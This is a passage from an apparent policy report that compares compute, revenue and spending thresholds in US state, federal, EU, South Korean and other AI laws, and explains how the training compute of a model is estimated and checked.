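69.4 million x $2 = $139 million

and falls within SB 1047. At $1 an hour the same run costs $69 million and falls outside it, although the model is identical. As chips became cheaper per operation, a developer could have trained larger and larger models without reaching $100 million.

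SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, dropped the training-cost test and added a revenue test for the heavier duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 the stricter of the two. Companies that spend heavily often also have high revenue, but a new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would have had every duty under SB 1047 and has only the short list under SB 53. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

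New York made the same change partway through its own process. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes two cost tests in the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. A model counted as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and a developer counted as large if it had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A separate test covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

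Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it through what New York calls a chapter amendment. She signed that amendment, A. 9449, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A. 9449 removes the $100 million training-cost test and the distillation test, though published accounts of the act disagree about this. It repeals the entire article that contained them and replaces it with one that defines a frontier model by operations alone and a large frontier developer by revenue alone. The new article does not mention distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reads the amendment the same way. Because the repeal takes effect on the same day as the original act, the June 2025 tests will never apply to anyone.

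Distilling a frontier model into a small, cheap one no longer brings a company under the New York law unless the small model itself took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is rare.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to pass any change. New York and Illinois wrote the same numbers into their statutes, so a change in California would not alter theirs, though it would put pressure on them to follow. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

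### Michigan's spending test and the Massachusetts bill

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It would cover a developer that has produced at least one foundation model with computing worth $5 million or more, and whose foundation models from the past 12 months together used computing worth at least $100 million. The bill values computing at the market price of renting it, so computing on a developer's own chips also counts.

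Adding up the cost of a year's models prevents a company from staying below the threshold by training twenty models at $5 million each, a gap the other laws leave open. But a developer that stopped producing new models for a year would no longer be covered, even if millions of people still used its old ones. And since the definition refers to models a company "has developed", it would not clearly cover a newcomer during its first large training run.

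Michigan's bill would impose heavier duties than California's law. Covered developers would have to publish a safety protocol, a risk report at least every 90 days and a yearly outside audit, and would face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop activities that presented an imminent critical risk, a power that none of the three enacted laws contains. This power is closer to the court-ordered blocking in Anthropic's leaked federal draft than to a licence.

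The bill has not become law. The House Judiciary Committee reported it to the full House on September 11, 2025, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Journal of the House* (2025), but it then went to other committees. LegiList's *HB 4668* lists the bill as still in committee, with its latest action on March 19, 2026. Its duties were to start on January 1, 2026, so lawmakers would have to change that date before passing it.

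Massachusetts began with *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (S. 2630, 2025), a near copy of SB 53. The bill has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and the same $1 million maximum penalty, but reports go to the attorney general. A committee put the bill forward in October 2025 in response to a petition from Senator Barry Finegold.

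The Senate has since attached AI rules to a much larger bill, which Finegold also steered, a $575.4 million economic development package that it passed on July 23, 2026. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) describes the rules as guardrails against catastrophes. Large developers would have to hire independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This is more demanding than the Illinois check, in which an auditor reviews once a year whether the company followed its rules, not the models themselves.

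Anthropic supports the proposal, while Google and OpenAI oppose it. OpenAI asked Massachusetts to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). In early September the package was still before a conference committee, where members of the two chambers negotiate a common text. Lawmakers can still vote after the usual July 31 deadline because new rules let them hold formal sessions on such bills later in the year (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

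### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers offer their models to users in every state, and all the duties in the three enacted laws have taken effect. Computing costs $2 per chip-hour, as in the example above, so 10^26 operations cost $139 million.

Alder is a rich technology company with a model well above the compute threshold. Birch is a start-up that has spent its investors' money on one very large model. Cedar is as rich as Alder but has trained three medium-sized models in the past year. Dunmore is a private university in New York State that has used donated computing power to train an unusually large model for academic research.

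| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Value of the year's computing | California and Illinois | New York | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Michigan HB 4668 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 x 10^26 | $20 billion | $417 million | All duties | All duties | Covered | Covered |
| Birch | 1.2 x 10^26 | $40 million | $167 million | Step-one duties only | Step-one duties only | Covered | Covered |
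| Cedar | 4 x 10^25 for each of three models | $20 billion | $167 million | No duties | No duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Dunmore | 1.2 x 10^26 | $3 billion | $167 million | All duties | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

A developer's obligations depend on which measure a law uses. Birch and Cedar bought the same amount of computing, and Michigan's bill would treat them alike. The enacted laws place few requirements on Birch and none on Cedar, whether or not Cedar has a safety team. Even if Birch's model were the most capable in the world, Birch would not have to write a safety framework until its revenue grew.

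Dunmore's result is odder because the revenue test, though meant to identify well-resourced companies, counts gross revenue of any kind, and a large university can exceed $500 million from tuition, grants and hospital fees. California's law has no exemption for universities. Illinois has none either, although its definition of a "person" refers to nongovernmental organisations, which may leave out public universities. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. Universities in other states can't use that exemption. The problem is mostly theoretical for now, because few universities could assemble $167 million worth of computing for one model. A university model the size of GPT-3 would fall far below every threshold in the table except possibly Michigan's $5 million, and Michigan would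 also require $100 million over the year.

### Developers based in other states and countries

None of the three laws limits its duties to companies with headquarters in the state. New York's law is the most explicit about its reach, applying only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A San Francisco company that sells a chatbot subscription to someone in Brooklyn has deployed its model in New York and comes under the law. The law would not cover an unreleased model that the same company trained in Texas and that only its California staff used. It would cover that model if the company's New York office started using it, because the model would then be operating partly in the state.

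SB 53 has no comparable clause on territory. Its definitions refer to a "person" who trains a frontier model, so a literal reading would cover a developer anywhere in the world. But the US Constitution limits a state's power over people and conduct with no real connection to it, so California would need to show a connection, such as an office, customers or employees in the state. It could easily do this for the leading American developers. The Illinois law also has no general clause on territory, and mentions activity "in this State" only in its rules on disclosure statements.

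The laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Suppose a company in Beijing with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above 10^26 operations and posts the weights online. All three laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so the company has arguably deployed it in New York once people there can download it. New York law would then require the company to produce a safety framework, incident reports and a disclosure statement. But the state's remedy is a fine, which a company with no assets or staff in the United States could ignore. The laws don't authorise officials to block the download, and a New York business that runs the model doesn't take on these duties, because the laws place them on the developer.

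An American company can't easily escape these laws in the same way. Even if it moved its headquarters out of California and its data centres out of Illinois, selling to customers in those states would still give it a connection that a court could recognise. To avoid New York's law entirely, it would have to keep its frontier models out of one of the country's largest markets, which would cost most large developers far more than publishing a framework.

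## Thresholds in national and European Union rules

The European Union and South Korea both have compute thresholds in force, so a developer that left the American market to avoid the three states' laws would still face thresholds abroad. The US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. A bill in Congress would restore the same threshold with much heavier duties and stop the states from enforcing most of their own.

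### Executive Order 14110

CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in American state bills to President Biden's 2023 order. The order set general thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, and a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The cluster of 25,000 chips described earlier would pass 10^23 operations in less than three hours.

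The cluster threshold applied only to machines connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and the owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The network condition, also described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), distinguishes a machine built for large training runs from a warehouse of loosely connected computers. If each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, the threshold equals about 100,000 chips.

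Reports on models covered the company's training plans, its protection of the model weights and its safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The Commerce Department could replace the order's numerical thresholds. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order.

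Ansari argues that the order showed compute-based reporting to be administratively workable. That conclusion seems generous for a scheme that lasted less than 15 months and never got its permanent rule. Ansari concedes that nobody tested whether a company with a reason to mislead would report accurately.

### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform and sets no compute threshold for the definition. The European Commission added one in guidelines of July 2025, which treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. This threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech would still fall outside the definition because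 it can perform only one task.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. The American frontier laws all have much higher thresholds. Cedar, the invented company with three models of 4 x 10^25 operations each, has no duties in California but would have duties in the EU for all three.

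Cedar's models would also exceed the Act's other threshold, 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. This presumption triggers the heavier duties described earlier.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. So a company that has planned and budgeted for a run of 3 x 10^25 operations can't wait until the run finishes to notify the Commission.

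A provider that disagrees can argue in its notification that the model, because of its particular characteristics, exceptionally does not pose systemic risk. The provider has to show this, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

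Under the EU rules, a developer can therefore avoid the duties despite exceeding the threshold, or be subject to them despite falling below it. Neither is possible under the American state laws. Because EU officials have this discretion, a company slightly above the EU threshold may have to argue with them about whether the duties apply, while a company slightly above California's knows it is covered. Even so, the provider does not need a licence to train. It notifies the Commission and continues training without waiting for an answer.

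The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, the invented company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

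The 2026 amendments to the Act came from the digital omnibus, a Commission proposal of November 2025. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also proposed to give the AI Office more authority over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It included no changes to the 10^25 presumption or the notification procedure. The Commission could already change the 10^25 figure without a new law.

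### South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It places safety duties on systems whose total training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree, currently 10^26 operations. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced AI technology and poses risks that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. These two conditions give the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the law, much more room for judgement than a compute threshold alone would.

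A company that meets all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. It does not need permission to train. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The maximum fine is negligible for any company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the law depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

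The United Kingdom has no statutory compute threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, as Ansari describes. This avoids relying on a threshold that could go out of date, but a developer can refuse testing.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, don't use a compute figure either. A provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice officials test a model's answers before they accept the filing, which makes the scheme closer to a licence for public release than anything in the American state laws. Because the requirement depends on public use, a small chatbot can need approval even though a very large model used only inside a company may not.

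### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. They had released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June and then split it into separate bills for different committees, including this one. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) bases the bill's duties on compute, revenue and spending, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes them as depending on what a system can do.

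A frontier model is again a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. As in Illinois, the definition omits California's words about what a developer "intends to use", which leaves the start of coverage open to dispute. The bill then sorts developers into three tiers, counting affiliates and looking back over 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
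|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Adding a spending test changes who bears the heavier duties. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the period would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws. Dunmore, the invented university with $3 billion in annual revenue, would count as large in California but not under the bill, unless it spent far more on AI than the $167 million in its example. The federal test seems better at identifying organisations whose business is building frontier models. It also updates every month, so it could cover a fast-growing company before the next calendar year.

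The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close a gap in the state laws. The bill would also penalise small frontier developers, whom the state laws almost entirely exempt from penalties. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

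Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas the state laws leave the standard to the developer. Large developers would also have to register and pay a fee. The penalty for training a frontier model without a current registration would be $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York and Illinois.

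A very large developer would need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, with a report at least every six months. The organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own framework. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure, and two competent organisations could easily disagree. The bill would require the assessors, but not the developers, to hold a licence.

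The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The same clause requires the under secretary to choose the levels that best capture the models and developers posing catastrophic risk. These two requirements would conflict if a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, and only Congress could lower the compute threshold. The bill does not include a power like the EU's to designate a model below the threshold.

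### Emergency orders

Under the bill's strongest power, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without warning if the danger left no time to give one. The developer could ask for a hearing at the department, but courts could review the order at that stage only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face ten years in prison.

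By default, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The bill would give the secretary a power to block, like the one Amodei proposed in November, rather than a licensing power. It goes further than Anthropic's leaked draft because the secretary could act without a judge's order and defend the decision later. In return, the bill would bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They could still act on other grounds, so the bill might not have prevented the export controls of June 2026.

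### What would happen to the state thresholds

Section 9 of the bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban has no expiry date. A state could argue that its existing law can stand because the obligations in it are not "new". But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, and the clause covers enforcing a law as well as adopting one.

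The ban would protect anyone who builds an AI model of any size, although the bill's own duties begin at the 10^26 threshold. Michigan's pending bill would cover Cedar because of how much Cedar spends on computing each year. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, Michigan could not require Cedar to publish a risk report, and federal law would not require one either. Section 9 would also bar state rules on catastrophic risk that make a developer get certification, registration or "other approval" before training. No state has adopted a licence for training frontier models, and Section 9 would prevent states from adopting one to address catastrophic risk.

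States would lose the power to write the rules for developers, but they could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue developers under the federal act.

The companion proposal is broader but would last only three years unless Congress renewed it. It would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). The proposal was in Title I of the June draft and is not part of H.R. 9925. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could displace all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office prefers to call those laws "federalized", but Roll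 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

If Congress passed both as written, the state thresholds would remain law but trigger very few requirements. Section 9 would block the requirements for frameworks, audits and incident reports. The freeze would also block other state rules on how developers build models, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. It is harder to predict whether whistleblower protections would survive. They are not one of section 9's three areas, but a company could argue that a law protecting its safety staff regulates development. After three years the states could legislate on training data again, but the ban on their frontier safety rules would continue.

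Supporters of preemption want a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Frontier safety laws can account for little of the savings, whatever the total, because only three states have enacted them, all with the same thresholds, and a company can meet most of their requirements with one framework.

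Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn today's floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures generally in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Their worry is reasonable because developing a model and using it are hard to separate. For example, a rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm applies to a model's use, but the company may have to retrain the model to comply.

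### A rewrite after the midterms

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. As of September 9, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to committee in July. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and on November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal act but keep more protective ones in force. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors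 will have to reintroduce it.

A federal floor would be easy to apply to some state rules, such as California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours. The thresholds are harder to compare. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years must publish a framework under California's law but would not have to under the tiers introduced in July. A laboratory with little revenue and heavy spending would have to publish one under the July tiers but not under California's law. Because California's threshold is stricter for the first company and looser for the second, the final text will need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or single duties.

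### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, contains no threshold. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. The order did not cancel any state law, and the president can't do so alone, because preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency rule that Congress has authorised.

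The administration has also tried other routes. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI went to court over the Colorado law, which covered high-risk uses of AI, not frontier training. Colorado replaced the law with a milder version before any court ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

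In Utah, political pressure was enough to stop a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that used California's two thresholds. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The administration has so far had more success discouraging new thresholds than removing existing ones, since all three state laws still stand.

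### The instruments compared

Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, is not in this table because it selects models by a classified test of their abilities.

| Instrument | Measure | Number | Duty or effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | Training compute | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
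| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Peak speed and network speed | 10^20 operations per second; 100 gigabits per second | Report location and total power | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Range of tasks, with training compute as a guide | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute, or designation | 10^25, rebuttable | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
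| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute, technology and risk | 10^26 | Manage risks and send results to the ministry | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Training compute, then revenue and spending | 10^26; $50 million and $1 billion; $5 billion and $10 billion | Reporting for all; framework, audit and registration for large developers; outside assessment for very large ones | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
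| Three-year freeze | None | None | Suspends state laws on model development | Discussion draft |
| Executive Order 14365 | None | None | Lawsuits and funding limits aimed at state AI laws | In effect |

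## How the computing power of a training run is counted and checked

Every compute threshold depends on a total that the developer normally calculates itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. The first is the formula given earlier, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. The second estimates the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, without any information about the hardware.

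### Counting from parameters and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. That makes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

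A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) that trains on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 x 10^13) therefore needs

6 x 10^12 x 1.7 x 10^13 = 1.02 x 10^26 operations

and falls just above the threshold in the state laws. With 16 trillion tokens the total would be 9.6 x 10^25, just below it.

A smaller model can need more compute than a larger one if it trains on more data. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for a total of 7.5 x 10^22 floating-point operations. Another has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 x 10^23.

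The formula works for dense models, in which every parameter acts on every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to about 10^25 operations. The formula also leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are a small share of the total unless the model trains on very long passages.

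### How far estimates can differ

The cluster of 25,000 chips from the earlier example, running at 40% of peak speed, would finish the 1.02 x 10^26 run in 118 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days, but not the share of peak speed, would have to assume a share in the usual range of 20% to 60%. The estimate could be anywhere from 5.1 x 10^25 to 1.5 x 10^26, which spans the threshold. The outsider could instead calculate the total from the number of parameters and tokens, but leading developers rarely publish them.

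The two methods can also give different totals because the formula leaves out some of the work the chips do. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they do this throughout the model, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The formula would then give 9 x 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.2 x 10^26. The Commission does not require providers to count the repeated work, and the state laws don't mention it.

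The Commission lets a provider use any method, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A reported total of 1.0 x 10^26 could therefore represent an actual total anywhere from 7 x 10^25 to 1.3 x 10^26. Providers must document their assumptions and report two significant figures, although a 30% margin doesn't support that much precision. They must also count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so using 8-bit numbers to speed up a run doesn't reduce its total.

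The state laws set no margin of error. A California developer that honestly estimates its training run at 9.5 x 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, has no assurance that it will be excused if the true figure is 1.05 x 10^26. This matters only near the threshold, since a model at 5 x 10^26 is above it by any counting method.

### What counts towards the total

Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the total includes computing power used "for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning", and other material modifications by the developer. New York and Illinois use the same rule. The European Commission's guidelines set a broader general rule that a provider should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model’s capabilities", and they list examples of what counts and what doesn't.

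| Computing used for | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | Does not count | Not mentioned |
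| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model used for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is training material written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards all of the output, none of that computing counts. Likewise, a developer has to count an abandoned training run if it reuses the saved weights, but not if it starts again from scratch.

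The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, providers count only the computing that directly updates the model's parameters, so they leave out the computing used to generate data.

Distillation shows how much these details can matter. Suppose a company has a trillion-parameter model that took 3 x 10^26 operations to train. It has this model write 10 trillion tokens of private text, then trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on them. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the larger model makes predictions without adjusting its weights:

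- training the small model: 6 x 10^11 x 10^13 = 6 x 10^24
- generating its data: 2 x 10^12 x 10^13 = 2 x 10^25

The Commission excludes the 3 x 10^26 operations that trained the larger model. But its rule on private synthetic data appears to include the operations used to generate the text, which brings the small model's total to 2.6 x 10^25. That total would put the small model above the EU threshold, although its own training is well below it. In California, the small model would be far below the 10^26 threshold with or without the generated text.

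### The one-third rule for modified models

Developers often build on a model that another company trained. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a guide, a change counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same amount of extra data takes more operations on a larger model. If the modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the fraction applies to the legal threshold instead. For an original model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 x 10^24. Secrecy about the original total can therefore lower the limit for companies that modify the model. A company modifying a model that took 3 x 10^26 operations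 could use up to 10^26 if it knew or could estimate that total, but only about a thirtieth as much if it couldn't.

A company that modifies a model and passes the compute limit has to document only its changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the limit.

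The state laws have no such fraction. California's and New York's definitions are based on the computing power that a developer itself uses or intends to use, so the natural reading is that a company fine-tuning someone else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer unless its own share exceeds the threshold. Under an Illinois Senate amendment, the original developer would not be responsible for an unaffiliated company's modified version, and the modifier would be covered only if it met the definition for that version. The engrossed bill does not contain this clause.

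### A borderline case

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 x 10^25 operations and then uses 3 x 10^25 more for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches 10^26 alone, but the total is 1.1 x 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model in all three states. If the cluster of 25,000 chips runs at the same speed throughout, pretraining takes 93 days and reinforcement learning another 35. The total passes 10^25 on day 12 and 10^26 on day 116.

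The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, the provider has two weeks from the date of the estimate to notify the Commission. The model counts as having systemic risk only once its training compute crosses the threshold, for example on day 12 of the run.

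In California and New York, the date coverage begins depends on the developer's plans. Both laws cover a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but neither defines the phrase. It most naturally means starting the run that produces the model's weights, not buying chips or running small trials. The Commission similarly dates a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run. If the developer planned both pretraining and reinforcement learning from the outset, coverage begins on day 1. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only after pretraining, coverage probably begins with that decision, on day 93 or later. The developer's budgets and internal messages may be the only evidence of when it decided.

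In Illinois, whose definition omits intention, the developer could argue for day 116.

The date matters most for large developers in New York, because they must file a disclosure statement before training. A developer that planned both stages would have to file before day 1. If it released the pretrained model first and added the reinforcement learning later, only the second version would need a transparency report.

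The result changes if a second, unrelated company carries out the reinforcement learning. Its 3 x 10^25 operations are 37.5% of the original total, so in the EU it becomes the provider of the modified model. California's law would cover a single company that did all the training, but neither of these two appears to be a frontier developer, because one used 8 x 10^25 operations and the other 3 x 10^25.

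### Who checks the figure

*California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained or modified and estimate the cumulative compute of each. No state official repeats the calculation. California's transparency reports need not include the total, and the New York State Assembly's text does not list it among the contents of the disclosure statement that New York will require. New York's new office could require the total without another law, because it may decide what further information the statement must contain.

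The Illinois audit also won't catch the error if a company wrongly puts its total at 9 x 10^25 operations, because only a company that already accepts that it is covered will hire an auditor.

The EU goes further by requiring a provider's notification to include its compute estimate and explain how it was calculated. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to submit a required notification. Even so, Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the earlier US reporting scheme set up an independent technical means of confirming what developers report. Pistillo and colleagues list the ability to verify compute after training among its advantages as a measure. This is possible in principle, but it requires a verifier with access to the records.

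If a developer publishes a model's parameters and training tokens, anyone can apply the formula. Otherwise, outside researchers have to estimate computing power from the number of chips and the training time, and they know much more about the chips than about how they were used. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres that house 15% of the total. But a data centre with 100,000 chips might be used to train one model, train ten, or answer customers' questions. These estimates can give a regulator good reason to ask a company for its records, but they can't show that a particular model passed a threshold.

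Large training runs are hard to hide from satellites, which reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a site of that size would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations.

### Cloud records, power meters and chip counters

Ansari rates methods of monitoring computing power by how close they are to practical use.

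| Method | What it could show | Maturity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, type of chip and network use | Usable now | Leaves out a company's own data centres and totals across several providers |
| Software that recognises training from power and network patterns | Whether a cluster is training a model | Usable now where the provider cooperates | Does not count the operations |
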